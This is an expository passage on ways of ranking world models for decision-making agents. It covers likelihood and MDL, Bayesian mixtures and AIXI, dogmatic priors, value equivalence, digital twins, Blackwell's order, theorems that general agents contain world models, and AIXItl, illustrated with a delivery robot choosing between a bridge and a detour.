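The right-hand side is the Bayes factor. If the agents start with different amounts of wealth, their initial wealth acts as the prior. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) sets the total wealth of all bettors to 1, so each bettor's wealth is the posterior probability of its model, and the market price is the wealth-weighted average of their predictions.

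Likelihood therefore ranks models by how well their agents did, provided that the agents' reward is money and the builder makes them bet by Kelly's rule. A delivery robot has a different reward and a different builder, so this ranking may not hold for it. Money won on past bets also describes performance on the observed data, whereas a proved comparison concerns the expected reward in the real environment.

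### Ten safe crossings

The difference matters for the robot choosing between the old bridge and the detour. Suppose somebody has driven across the bridge ten times without an accident. Model A (p = 0) gave this a probability of 1, and model B (p = 0.5) gave it (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. The Bayes factor favours A by 1024 to 1. Under MDL, A encodes the data in 10 fewer bits, so B would rank higher only if its own description were more than 10 bits shorter than A's.

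The engineer's finding that p lies between 0.1 and 0.4 still holds, so the agent built from B is still provably better. Ten crossings can easily go well even if p is 0.1, so they don't contradict the finding.

Two more models help locate the problem. Model C starts with a uniform prior over p from 0 to 1, and model D starts with one over the engineer's range. Both are updated on the ten crossings before the robot plans its route.

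| Model | Probability of ten safe crossings | Bits to encode them | Predicted value of crossing | Route chosen | Real points per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (p = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | bridge | −3.4 to −0.1 |
| D (p from 0.1 to 0.4) | 0.094 | 3.4 | −0.89 | detour | 0.5 |
| C (p from 0 to 1) | 0.091 | 3.5 | 0.083 | detour | 0.5 |
| B (p = 0.5) | 0.001 | 10 | −4.5 | detour | 0.5 |

Model A has the highest likelihood but earns the fewest points, and the other three tie, including B, which has the lowest likelihood. Model C does well even though it uses nothing from the engineer. Its average for p after ten safe crossings is 1/12, which makes crossing worth 1 − 11/12 = 0.083, well below the 0.5 for the detour. Bayesian reasoning about p leads to the right decision here, unlike choosing the more probable of A and B.

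The designer accepts that p is between 0.1 and 0.4, so models A and B are both false and should both have a prior of zero. A Bayesian who conditions on all the axioms therefore cannot rank them, and could fairly object to comparing them. But people often choose between models they know to be false, because every map and every simulator has errors. The proved comparison still applies to such choices, since it does not require either model to be true.

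More data would soon rule out model A, because a single collapse reduces its probability to zero. A slightly less extreme model can take much longer to rule out. Suppose A is replaced by a model with p = 0.04. The agent built from it values crossing at 0.56 and still takes the bridge. If p is really 0.1, a typical record of 100 crossings contains ten collapses. The model with p = 0.04 needs 51.7 bits to encode such a record and B needs 100, so the Bayes factor in favour of the model that produces the worse agent is now greater than 10¹⁴. On average, each further crossing adds half a bit to this lead. Model C needs 50.6 bits and has moved ahead of both, and the agent built from it takes the detour.

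The trouble arises when the designer has to pick one model from a set that does not contain the truth. Averaging over the same set would not have helped. If she gave A and B equal priors and kept both, after ten safe crossings the average probability of a collapse would be 0.0005, and the robot would cross. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* cites earlier work in which both MDL and Bayesian averaging may fail badly when the truth is outside the set. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* addresses the same problem for classifiers.

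Model C can also lead the robot to make a mistake. After 21 safe crossings, the model's average for p falls to 1/23, and the robot takes the bridge. If p is 0.1, the probability of 21 safe crossings in a row is about 11%. Model D never leads to this mistake, whatever the data, because it gives no weight to any p below 0.1.

### Planning with a mixture

Models C and D are mixtures, with one model for each value of p. For a mixture ξ with weights w, the value of a policy is the weighted average of its values in the individual models:

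V(π, ξ) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν)

If the axioms T prove that one agent is better than another, the first agent is better in every environment that fits T, so it is also better on average over any mixture of those environments. This is why D takes the detour after any amount of data.

A mixture can also choose an action that none of its models would choose. Suppose the town has two bridges, and exactly one of them will collapse under the robot. One model says it is the north bridge and the other says it is the south bridge. An agent built from either model drives confidently across the other bridge. With equal weights, the mixture values each crossing at

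0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5

and the robot takes the detour. A designer who first selects the more probable model loses this option.

If value under the mixture is the measure of performance, the mixture always comes out on top. An exact planner that uses ξ picks the policy with the highest V(π, ξ), so an agent built from any other model ν cannot score higher:

V(B(ξ), ξ) ≥ V(B(ν), ξ)

This needs no search for a proof, since it only repeats the definition of B. Aslanides and colleagues call the resulting agent AIξ. When the mixture contains every computable environment, with weights 2^(−K(ν)), the agent is AIXI, Hutter's model of a maximally intelligent agent. A designer who takes it as an axiom that μ was drawn at random with exactly the weights in ξ need not search further, at least if she has an exact planner. With a time limit the inequality may fail, since planning with a mixture of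 a thousand models takes longer than planning with one.

But the robot makes its deliveries in μ and not in ξ, so the designer needs some reason to think that the two are close. Veness and colleagues prove a bound, adapted from Hutter, on how far the mixture's predictions can be from the true probabilities. At every step, take the difference between the probabilities that μ and ξ give to each possible observation and reward, square it, and add up the squares. If μ is one of the models in the mixture, the expected total over all steps, however many there are, is at most

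ln(1/w(μ))

The proof has three steps:

1. The sum of squares at each step is at most the expected value of ln(μ/ξ), the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of what happens and the mixture's.
2. These logarithms add up over the steps to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole history.
3. The mixture is a sum in which w(μ) × μ is one term, so ξ gives any history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. The ratio can therefore never exceed 1/w(μ).

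With a million equally weighted models, the total error is at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. For the universal mixture in AIXI, the bound is K(μ) × ln 2, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total error is at most 693. Because the total stays finite over an endless run, the error per step must shrink towards zero.

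If μ is not in the mixture, the bound has an extra term that measures how far the nearest model is from μ. If the mixture contains only p = 0.04 and p = 0.5 and the true p is 0.1, this term grows by about 0.034 with every crossing, so the bound does not guarantee that the errors shrink to zero.

A designer who predicts with only the single best MDL model gets a much weaker guarantee. *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* proves a bound on the total error of order 1/w(μ) instead of ln(1/w(μ)). For a million equally weighted models, that is a million instead of 13.8. The paper also gives an example in which the error gets that large. Even then, the error can do little practical harm. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* describes a fair coin among many slightly biased ones, where the total is just as large but spread over so many flips that each prediction is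 nearly right.

*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* explains that people accept the weaker guarantee because computing the full mixture is often infeasible, and even a good approximation takes a lot of computation. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* says that a mixture converges quickly even on an unfavourable set of models but takes more computation than MDL. It concludes that users of MDL have to choose the set of models and the prior carefully.

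### Priors that ruin an agent

The bound on prediction error holds for any sequence of actions, but it covers only predictions about the results of actions the agent actually takes. A robot that always takes the detour will soon predict the detour accurately, but its predictions about the bridge may stay wrong forever.

When a predictor only observes a sequence, the data eventually corrects any bias in a universal prior, which is one that rules out no computable possibility. But an agent chooses which data it will see, so a bad prior can lead it to avoid the data that would correct the prior. Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors that have this effect.

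The indifference prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. The actions work like two buttons on a remote control, where a coin toss before each step decides whether the buttons keep their functions or swap them. The prior puts its weight on a set of environments, one for each possible series of m tosses. All these series have the same length, and therefore the same weight. Whatever the agent presses, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the underlying environment. All policies then have the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The construction stops working if the agent's lifetime is extended beyond m steps.

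The dogmatic prior makes an agent stick to an arbitrary policy, which could be one that does very little. The prior puts high weight on environments where all reward stops permanently once the agent departs from the policy. As long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold, the agent judges no other action worth the risk. It never departs from the policy, so it never finds out that doing so would not end its reward.

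Aslanides (2016) tried this in *AIXIJS* on a simulated agent in a small maze. The agent believed that the squares next to it were very probably traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It lost 1 point per step by waiting in the corner. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run and never collected a reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third example, a prior that keeps AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, from acting at all.

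These priors are artificial, but nothing in the theory excludes them, and the problem persists in a milder form under better priors. Aslanides reports a theorem that no agent of this type whose mixture includes all computable environments eventually performs optimally in every one of them. At some point the agent expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains, so it stops exploring, and in some environments that decision is wrong.

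More exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a model from the posterior, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. The agent will sometimes draw a model without traps and leave its corner, and the average gap between its performance and the best possible then shrinks to zero. This is less reassuring if the environment does contain traps, because an agent that explores enough to meet such a standard will eventually fall into one. It then counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from inside the trap.

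### An agent that trusts the simplest model

Instead of averaging over models or drawing one at random, an agent can act on the model with the shortest description. Aslanides and colleagues included such an MDL agent in their 2017 experiments with AIXIjs, a program that runs simulated agents in a web browser. Their published rule selects the model with the smallest value of

K(ν) − λ × log P(D | ν)

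and plans with it as if it were true. The constant λ determines how much the data counts relative to simplicity. With λ = 1 and logarithms to base 2, this is the two-part description length. The experiments used a stricter rule, which the paper describes as effectively λ = 0: keep the simplest model until an observation occurs that it gave a probability of exactly zero, then move on to the next simplest.

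The test environment was a ten-by-ten maze of tiles. One tile hid a dispenser that gave 100 points with probability θ whenever the agent stood on it. The agent lost 1 point for each step onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It could see only whether the neighbouring tiles were walls, so the dispenser looked like any other tile until it gave a reward. The agent knew the layout and θ but not the dispenser's location, which left one model per tile. Programs for these models differ only in a pair of coordinates, so description length hardly distinguishes them. The experimenters instead ranked the models by their order in a list, which ran row by row from the agent's starting corner, so a "simple" model was roughly one that placed the dispenser close to the start.

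When the dispenser always paid out (θ = 1), the MDL agent clearly beat an AIξ agent that gave every location the same prior. The MDL agent checked the nearby tiles one after another, ruling a tile out after a single visit without a reward. The AIξ agent gave a lot of weight to the many locations deep in the maze and headed towards them before searching the area near the start.

This is weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks. The thesis points out that one of the "simplest" models happened to be true. If the dispenser had been at the far end of the list, the same ordering would have sent the MDL agent through every other reachable tile first. The AIξ agent was also handicapped by planning only six steps ahead, which Aslanides and colleagues suggest made planning difficult once it had ruled out most of the nearby locations. It even did worse with the reliable dispenser than with an unreliable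 one. The comparison shows that a prior that suits the environment beats a uniform one. A Bayesian would accept this, since an AIξ agent can use the same ordering as its prior.

With θ = 0.75, the MDL agent failed completely. The first model on its list placed the dispenser at the starting tile, so the agent stayed there and waited. Under that model, t steps without a payout have a probability of

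(1 − θ)^t = 0.25^t

After four steps this is 0.4%, and after the full 200 steps about 10⁻¹²⁰. It never reaches zero, so the agent never gives up the model. Aslanides adds in a footnote that the agent would eventually give up the model in a long enough run, but only because the computer would round the number down to zero.

The strict rule fails in a noisy environment because almost nothing is impossible there. The published formula with λ above zero should not have this weakness. Each step without a payout would add 2λ to the score of the first model and nothing to the scores of models that place the dispenser elsewhere. With λ = 1, the agent would leave once the accumulated penalty exceeded the difference in complexity. For neighbouring tiles, that might take a step or two. The thesis leaves this version to future work, so these experiments do not show how well it would perform. The agent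 would still act on one model at a time, so it would cross one of the two bridges where an agent using a mixture would take the detour.

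## Ranking models by usefulness for one task or for many

To choose between the old bridge and the detour, a delivery robot only needs to know whether the probability of a collapse is above or below 1/22. Many engineers therefore judge a model by the decisions it supports, whether or not anyone has proved anything about those decisions in advance. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a model only needs to reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. A model that serves one task well may serve another badly, so the ranking depends on the task.

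### What a planner needs from its model

Many planners work out the value of a policy with the Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It applies to environments with states, where a state (such as the robot's cell in a corridor) contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The planner starts with any guess v(s) of the total reward to come from each state s, and replaces it with a better one:

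new v(s) = average of [r + γ × v(s′)]

Here r is the next reward and s′ is the next state. The average covers the actions the policy may pick in s and their possible results, weighted by the model's probabilities. If the planner repeats the update, the guesses approach the policy's true value under that model, whatever the first guess was. In the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, a first guess of 0 for the policy "always go left" becomes −1, then −1.9, then −2.71, and approaches −10.

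The model affects this calculation only through the average. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and set of functions v, if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets.

A value-equivalent model can be quite wrong about where the robot will go. Suppose a road takes the robot to the harbour half the time and to the station half the time, but a model always sends it to the market. If the reward to come is 0 from the harbour, 5 from the market and 10 from the station, the average is 5 in both cases, so a planner that uses only this function v gets the same result from the model as from the true probabilities. A second function, with 0 for the harbour, 0 for the market and 10 for the station, exposes the error, because its true average is 5 but the model's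 is 0. Only the true probabilities (1/2 for the harbour, 0 for the market and 1/2 for the station) give the right average for both functions.

The paper proves that each added policy or function can only shrink the set of models that are value equivalent to the environment, and that with all policies and all functions, only the true model can remain. To rule out every other model in a finite environment, it is enough to use one policy per action, which always takes that action, and as many independent functions as there are states.

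The paper also proves that the model with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent even when another model in the same class is. In experiments on two small games and on balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers recorded random actions, trained models of limited capacity for either likelihood or value equivalence, planned with each model, and ran the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models did better, especially at low capacity. In some runs they had an unfair advantage, because their training used the true value functions of randomly generated policies. They also did better when the training used only functions that the agent could represent, which requires no such knowledge.

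*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker condition: the model must give every policy its correct value, but the intermediate updates don't matter. Many models can meet this condition even when it covers all policies, and the paper proves that an optimal policy for any of them is also optimal in the real environment. These models may leave out whatever has no effect on reward. For example, if the advertisements on passing buses never affect any policy's reward, a model can predict them wrongly or ignore them. The guarantee can fail if the condition omits even one deterministic policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may give it the wrong value.

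By this result, if the axioms imply that ν₁ gives every policy its correct value, then an exact planner that uses ν₁ provably does at least as well as one that uses any other model. But the axioms would have to determine what every policy earns in the real environment, and a designer who knew that could just pick the best policy. The guarantee also holds for only one reward function. For example, a model without buses is useless if the robot is later rewarded for counting the advertising posters on them.

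### When the best predictor picks the wrong treatment

Hospitals and factories use digital twins, virtual models of a patient or a machine, to compare plans before trying one. *DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves that the twin with the best predictions can rank two plans in the wrong order while another twin of the same type ranks them correctly.

A small example shows how the proof works. Half of a hospital's patients are younger and half are older, and two models are available.

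| | Truth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a drug helps a younger patient | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability that it helps an older patient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Model 1 predicts better overall. Encoding the results with model 1 takes 0.059 more bits per patient than with the true probabilities, while model 2 takes 0.075 more. Suppose that helping a patient is worth 1 point and that surgery gives younger patients a guaranteed benefit worth 0.55 points. The drug is the better choice for them, since its true expected value is 0.7 points. An agent using model 1 would choose surgery because the model puts the drug's value at 0.5, while an agent using model 2 would choose the drug because that model puts it at 0.6.

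For the first theorem, Amad and van der Schaar assume that no model in the class matches the real system, so even the best one gives some recorded situation a wrong probability. They also need a second action in that situation, and they set its reward between the true probability and the best model's. For the second theorem, they also assume that another model in the class is closer to the truth at that point. If the reward is also below this other model's estimate, as 0.55 is below 0.6, the other model ranks the two actions correctly.

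The reward in the proof is chosen to fit the error, so the proof shows only that a suitable task exists. If surgery were worth 0.4 or 0.8, both models would lead to the correct choice for younger patients.

Other tasks favor model 1. If surgery is worth 0.4 to older patients, it is better than the drug, and model 1 picks it while model 2 picks the drug. When there are two possible outcomes and two models differ in predictive score, there is always a task on which the better predictor makes the better choice. If model 2's probability lay between the truth and model 1's in every situation, model 2 would predict at least as well as model 1. Since it predicts worse, its probability must lie outside that range in some situation, and a reward set between the range and model 2's probability will mislead only model 2. The theorems therefore show that decision-targeted models can be better for the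 decisions they target, not that they are better in general.

In one of the paper's toy systems, a quantity x changes by a − a³ plus some noise when the operator takes action a. The available models are all linear, with x changing by βa. The training data contain actions from −1.5 to 1.5, where the cubic term is often larger, and the best-fitting slope is about −0.35. But the operator only wants to choose between the actions −0.58, 0 and 0.58, and in that range the change in x rises with a. The best-fitting line therefore ranks the three actions in reverse order. Any line with a positive slope ranks them correctly, however badly it fits the rest of the data.

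Amad and van der Schaar train a twin both to predict well and to reproduce a ranking of candidate policies. Because the true ranking is unknown, they estimate each policy's value directly from recorded data. In tests on six simulated control tasks with five types of neural network, the operator used each twin to choose among six policies. The average loss compared with the best of the six fell from 4.08 to 1.88, while the prediction error rose from 1.21 to 1.41. In a cancer simulation, the loss on eleven treatment policies not used in training fell from 96 to 49, with large uncertainties. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings of these policies rose only from 0.40 to 0.50.

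Much of the improvement depends on the value estimates. On the simulated ant, a four-legged robot, choosing directly by those estimates led to no loss, while the twin trained on them lost 1.64. On three other tasks, the twin did better than choosing directly by the estimates. Where the estimates are good, the main advantage of a twin is that a doctor can inspect its simulations and reject an implausible one.

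### Better for every decision-maker

A designer who does not know the task in advance might look for a model that is better for every task. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell studied this kind of ranking for sources of information. A source produces a signal whose probabilities are known for each possible state of the world. One source ranks at least as high as another if every decision-maker, whatever her prior beliefs and payoffs, can expect to do at least as well with the first as with the second.

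Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be sound or weak, and a weak bridge always collapses. A strict inspector raises the alarm at every weak bridge, but also at half of the sound ones. A lenient inspector never raises a false alarm, but misses half of the weak bridges. The robot's payoffs are the same as before (1, −10 and 0.5 for the detour). A demolition firm earns 1 for tearing down a weak bridge, loses 10 for tearing down a sound one, and gets 0 for doing nothing. With the best use of each inspector's reports, they can expect to earn:

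| | Robot | Demolition firm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict inspector | 0.625 | 0 |
| Lenient inspector | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The strict inspector helps the robot because that inspector's silence proves that the bridge is sound. The strict inspector is silent a quarter of the time, and the robot takes the detour otherwise. The demolition firm needs proof that a bridge is weak, which only the lenient inspector's alarm provides. Blackwell's order does not rank the two inspectors because neither is better for everyone.

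A strict inspector is at least as useful for every decision as an assistant who passes on her reports but mixes up one in ten at random. Anyone who hears the inspector directly could introduce the same errors, so they can do at least as well as someone who hears the assistant. Conversely, by Blackwell's theorem, if one source is at least as useful as another for every decision-maker, the second is equivalent to a noisy copy of the first.

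In this setting, the decision-maker knows how often each inspector is wrong. She can allow for the errors or ignore the report, so an extra signal never lowers her expected payoff. A fixed agent builder doesn't allow for errors in its model, so a false model can lower the agent's payoff. Suppose that in the robot's model, the lenient inspector's silence always means the bridge is sound. Three quarters of the time the robot hears no alarm and crosses, although a third of those bridges are weak. It then earns −1.875 per trip on average, compared with 0.5 if it had no signal from the inspector.

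### The same two models at different prices

Blackwell's test, which asks whether one model is at least as good as another for every decision maker, can also be applied to false models, but it orders them differently. Suppose a bridge will collapse with probability p, a model's estimate of that probability is q, and crossing is the right choice whenever the true probability is below a threshold t set by the payoffs. An exact planner using the model chooses wrongly only if t lies between p and q. One model is therefore at least as good as another at every threshold exactly when its estimate lies between p and the other model's estimate, or equals one of them.

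Let p be 0.1. Model A's estimate of 0 is too low, and model B's estimate of 0.5 is too high. When a collapse subtracts 10 points, the threshold is 1/22, and the agent built from A wrongly crosses. With padded boxes, a collapse subtracts only 1 point, and the threshold rises to 1/4. Now the agent built from A is right to cross and earns 0.8 per trip on average, while the agent built from B still takes the detour and earns 0.5. The bridge, the models and the builder are the same in both cases, but changing the utility function (the rule that assigns points to results) reverses the ranking.

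Some comparisons hold under any such change, and a designer may be able to prove them. The engineer found that p lies between 0.1 and 0.4, so an estimate of 0.4 always lies between the true value and model B's estimate. A model with that estimate is therefore at least as good as model B, whatever a collapse costs. A model with an estimate of 0.3 can do worse than model B. If p is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.35, a robot using that model crosses the bridge, while a robot using model B correctly takes the detour.

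Instead of requiring one model to win at every threshold, one can average over thresholds. Imagine an agent that must choose between a ticket that pays 1 if the bridge collapses and a lottery that pays 1 with known probability t. If it chooses wrongly, it loses the difference between p and t. When t is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average loss is

(p − q)² / 2

So ranking models by average performance on these bets is the same as ranking them by squared error. Model A loses 0.005 on average and model B loses 0.08, so A ranks first even though it is worse for the original delivery job.

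This ranking depends on how we weight the thresholds. A very low threshold means that even a small chance of collapse should stop the robot, for example because it carries something irreplaceable. If we weight each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), which favours the extremes, the total loss equals, up to a constant factor, the extra description length per crossing under the model. This is about 0.53 bits for B and infinite for A, because A gives a collapse zero probability. Two common measures of accuracy therefore give different answers about which model is closer to the truth, and each corresponds to a different assumption about which tasks the robot will face.

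### What an agent must know to reach many goals

If a wide range of bets can reveal an agent's probabilities, then an agent that does well at a wide range of goals ought to have accurate probabilities. An early result of this type is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that the theorem proves much less than the claim people often cite it for, which is that whatever controls a system well must contain a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, and it counts that policy as the model, even though the policy could take the same action in every state. A robot that always takes the detour would therefore count as having a model, although its behaviour tells us only that the detour is the better route.

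The paper, which also appeared as *General agents need world models*, replaces this with a theorem about agents that accept many goals. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities do not change over time, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state and follows a deterministic policy for each goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the depot, then the harbour", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible probability.

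Anyone who can observe the agent's choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose P is 0.1 and the agent falls short of the best success rate by at most 10%. For goals of depth 11, the error is at most 0.14, which is more than P. For depth 101, it is at most 0.045, so the estimate lies between 0.055 and 0.145. That would be just accurate enough to decide that the delivery robot should avoid the bridge.

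The proof uses goals that amount to bets. The agent must try the same action in the same state many times, and its first move commits it to betting either that at most k of the tries will lead to a certain result or that more than k will. By raising k and noting where the agent switches bets, an observer can estimate the probability of that result implied by the agent's behaviour. With 100 tries and a probability of 0.1, a good agent switches when k is around ten.

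An agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step without its behaviour giving any information about the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent.

An experiment tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. This suggests that the worst-case condition is stricter than necessary, though the experiment covered only one type of small environment.

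Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for average performance, which also covers agents that choose at random. The goals are again bets on how many of n tries will succeed, and δ̄ is the average shortfall over all of them. The average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

√[(1 + 2γ) / (1 − 2γ)] / √n + δ̄ × (1 + 2γ) / (4γ)

plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. In this formula γ is not the discount factor. It is a number between 0 and 1/2 that sets how far from even a bet must be before the proof counts a wrong choice. With γ = 0.25, a thousand tries and an average shortfall of 2%, the two terms are 0.055 and 0.03, for a total of about 0.085.

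For a fixed γ, more tries do not reduce the second term. An agent with an average shortfall of 2% may fail completely at 2% of the goals, however many tries they involve. The bound of Richens and colleagues shrinks towards zero as the number of tries grows because their agent must reach a minimum standard on every goal.

### When the agent can't see everything

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random and see the state only imperfectly, provided that δ is below 1/2. The theorem holds even if all states look alike, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can reach such a goal without noticing, but it still has to know the probabilities to choose the right bet. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know anything. For example, an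 agent that always sees the same grey screen can perform perfectly on goals about what it sees.

Nayebi's results for this case concern predictions of future observations instead of hidden states. Even perfect answers to yes-or-no bets do not determine the agent's probabilities, since an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Bets against lotteries with known odds, like those on the bridge, do reveal them. With K evenly spaced odds, the mean squared error is at most

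2δ̄ + 1/(4K²)

where δ̄ is now the average shortfall on these bets. For ten different odds and a shortfall of 1%, this is 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. With only one lottery, the bound is at least 0.25 even for a perfect agent, which says almost nothing.

An agent in this position also needs memory. Suppose the robot sees the same dry road on two days, but received a flood warning the evening before one of them. If the warning changes which bet is clearly right, a robot that acts the same with or without it must fall short on at least one of the days. Nayebi turns this into a lower bound on the agent's average shortfall. The argument doesn't show that the agent must remember distinctions that affect none of the bets.

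### Does better performance mean a more accurate model?

An agent that does nearly as well as possible at a wide enough range of long goals must have accurate information about its environment. But as the goals multiply, ranking models by performance becomes ranking them by accuracy only for some averages, such as the one over evenly spread bets.

Varying the policies constrains a model differently from varying the goals. Grimm and colleagues allow every possible policy, but many different models remain equally good because the reward stays the same. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the goals vary. A designer who tests a thousand ways of delivering pizza may learn nothing about the buses, but a few goals that involve buses would require a model of them.

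The theorems also limit the error in a single competent agent's model, but they don't show which of two mediocre agents has the better model. If P is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the error limit is 0.045 for an agent that falls short by up to 10% and 0.047 for one that falls short by up to 20%. The second agent may well have a more accurate model but a worse planner. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent can know more than its performance suggests. It can also know less, since some of the knowledge behind its performance may have come from its builder.

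Even a very competent agent can miss rare events. With the same depth and a shortfall of 10%, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 may be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. Such an agent could treat a one-in-a-thousand collapse as impossible and still meet the standard on every goal. For a robot carrying irreplaceable cargo, the probability of that collapse could matter more than any other.

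Counterfactual questions also remain unanswered. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action does cannot, in general, settle what another action would have done on the same occasion. Suppose that two routes are each on time on half of all days. They may be on time on the same days, or on opposite days if, for instance, the traffic lights favour one road at the expense of the other. A robot that takes one route per day has the same chance of being on time in both cases. A designer who wants to know whether yesterday's late pizza would have arrived on time by the other route needs a model of what links the two routes.

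Finally, the theorems of Richens and colleagues and of Cifuentes, and Nayebi's result for agents that see the full state, all require that every state can be reached from every other. The bridge meets this condition only if somebody repairs it after each collapse. Otherwise, a robot can't attempt the crossing a hundred times, and the bets in these proofs depend on counting outcomes over repeated attempts. Nayebi's bets against lotteries don't need the condition, because each concerns a single attempt. An agent that does well at such bets must have roughly accurate probabilities on average, even if some of the bets are about a bridge that can collapse only once.

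## AIXItl and the Gödel machine, two designs that choose by proof

Two designs from the early 2000s, both developed at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, come close to ranking models by proof. Marcus Hutter's AIXItl lets a program choose actions only if there is a proof that the program never overestimates its own expected reward. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the other design, a machine that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

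Both designs compare whole programs, each containing a model, a planner and everything else the agent needs to choose its actions. If two programs differ only in their model, ranking the programs also ranks the models for the builder that the programs share.

### What a program can compute about AIXI

AIXI is the agent that plans exactly with the universal mixture ξ, in which every program that could be generating the environment has the weight 2^(−length of the program). In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter uses the same mixture to put policies in order of intelligence. Policy p is at least as intelligent as policy p′ if

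V(p, ξ | h) ≥ V(p′, ξ | h) for every history h

Here V(p, ξ | h) is p's expected reward under ξ, given h. AIXI comes first in this order by definition.

No program can compute these values exactly, but a program can approach them from below. It runs the candidate environments side by side for longer and longer. Whenever a candidate reproduces the history, the program multiplies the candidate's weight by the future reward it gives to p and adds the product to a running total. If rewards are never negative, the total never decreases, so it is always a lower bound on the value. (Hutter does not rescale the weights after each observation, but this does not affect the order of the policies because the scaling factor would be the same for all of them.) The total converges to the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing, because a candidate that has run for a million steps without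 an answer may still produce one. In general, no similar procedure approaches the value from above. Proving a lower bound on a program's value under ξ is therefore much easier than proving an upper bound.

Hutter designed AIXItl to compete with all programs of limited length and running time, however they choose their actions. He first considered an obvious shortcut, in which the agent averages over only those environment models that have at most l bits and run within time t, and plans exactly with the result. This would take about 2^l times as long as planning exactly with one such model. He rejected it because exact planners are weak competitors when time is short, as in chess.

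### Programs that rate themselves

In each cycle, meaning each round of action and observation, a program in AIXItl outputs an action and a number w. The number is the program's claim about the reward it will earn from then on. Claims would be useless if a program could output any number it liked, so Hutter admits only programs for which there is a proof that

w ≤ V(p, ξ | h) for every history h

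He calls a program with this property a valid approximation. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Before the first action, write down every string of L bits, and check whether it encodes a proof that some program is a valid approximation. Keep the programs for which there is such a proof.
2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. If a program has no answer after t steps, stop it, and record a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action for it.
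4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim.
5. Add the new observation and reward to the history, and go back to step 3.

Each program needs only one proof, because the statement covers every history. The program computes and outputs a new claim in each cycle. When rewards are never negative, a claim of 0 is always valid. Hutter describes programs that check their own claim in every cycle and fall back to 0 when the check fails. Such programs are easy to prove valid, because their code contains the check.

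Good programs can in principle meet the requirement. One can stop the procedure that approaches the best possible value from below after a fixed number of steps and use the total it has reached as the claim. The result is a valid approximation, and with enough steps its claim gets arbitrarily close to the best possible value.

Hutter's effective intelligence order ranks program p at least as high as p′ if p's claim is at least as high as that of p′ after every history. Suppose program 1 claims 5 after a dry night and 2 after a flood, while program 2 claims 4 after a dry night and 3 after a flood. Neither ranks above the other. AIXItl follows program 1 after a dry night and program 2 after a flood, so it acts on claims of 5 and 3 and ranks at least as high as both programs.

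The optimality theorem states that AIXItl is effectively at least as intelligent as any program that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than L bits. The proof is short, because AIXItl runs every such program and always takes the action of the one with the highest claimed reward. The code of AIXItl is also short, but up to constant factors, the preparation takes L² × 2^L steps and each cycle takes 2^l × t steps.

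### What the claims guarantee

AIXItl compares programs by the proved lower bound on performance that each one reports. Hutter grants that AIXItl is superior only to programs that justify their outputs. He doubts that complex programs can produce good actions without some process of justification, but concedes that it may take too long to turn that justification into a high enough bound.

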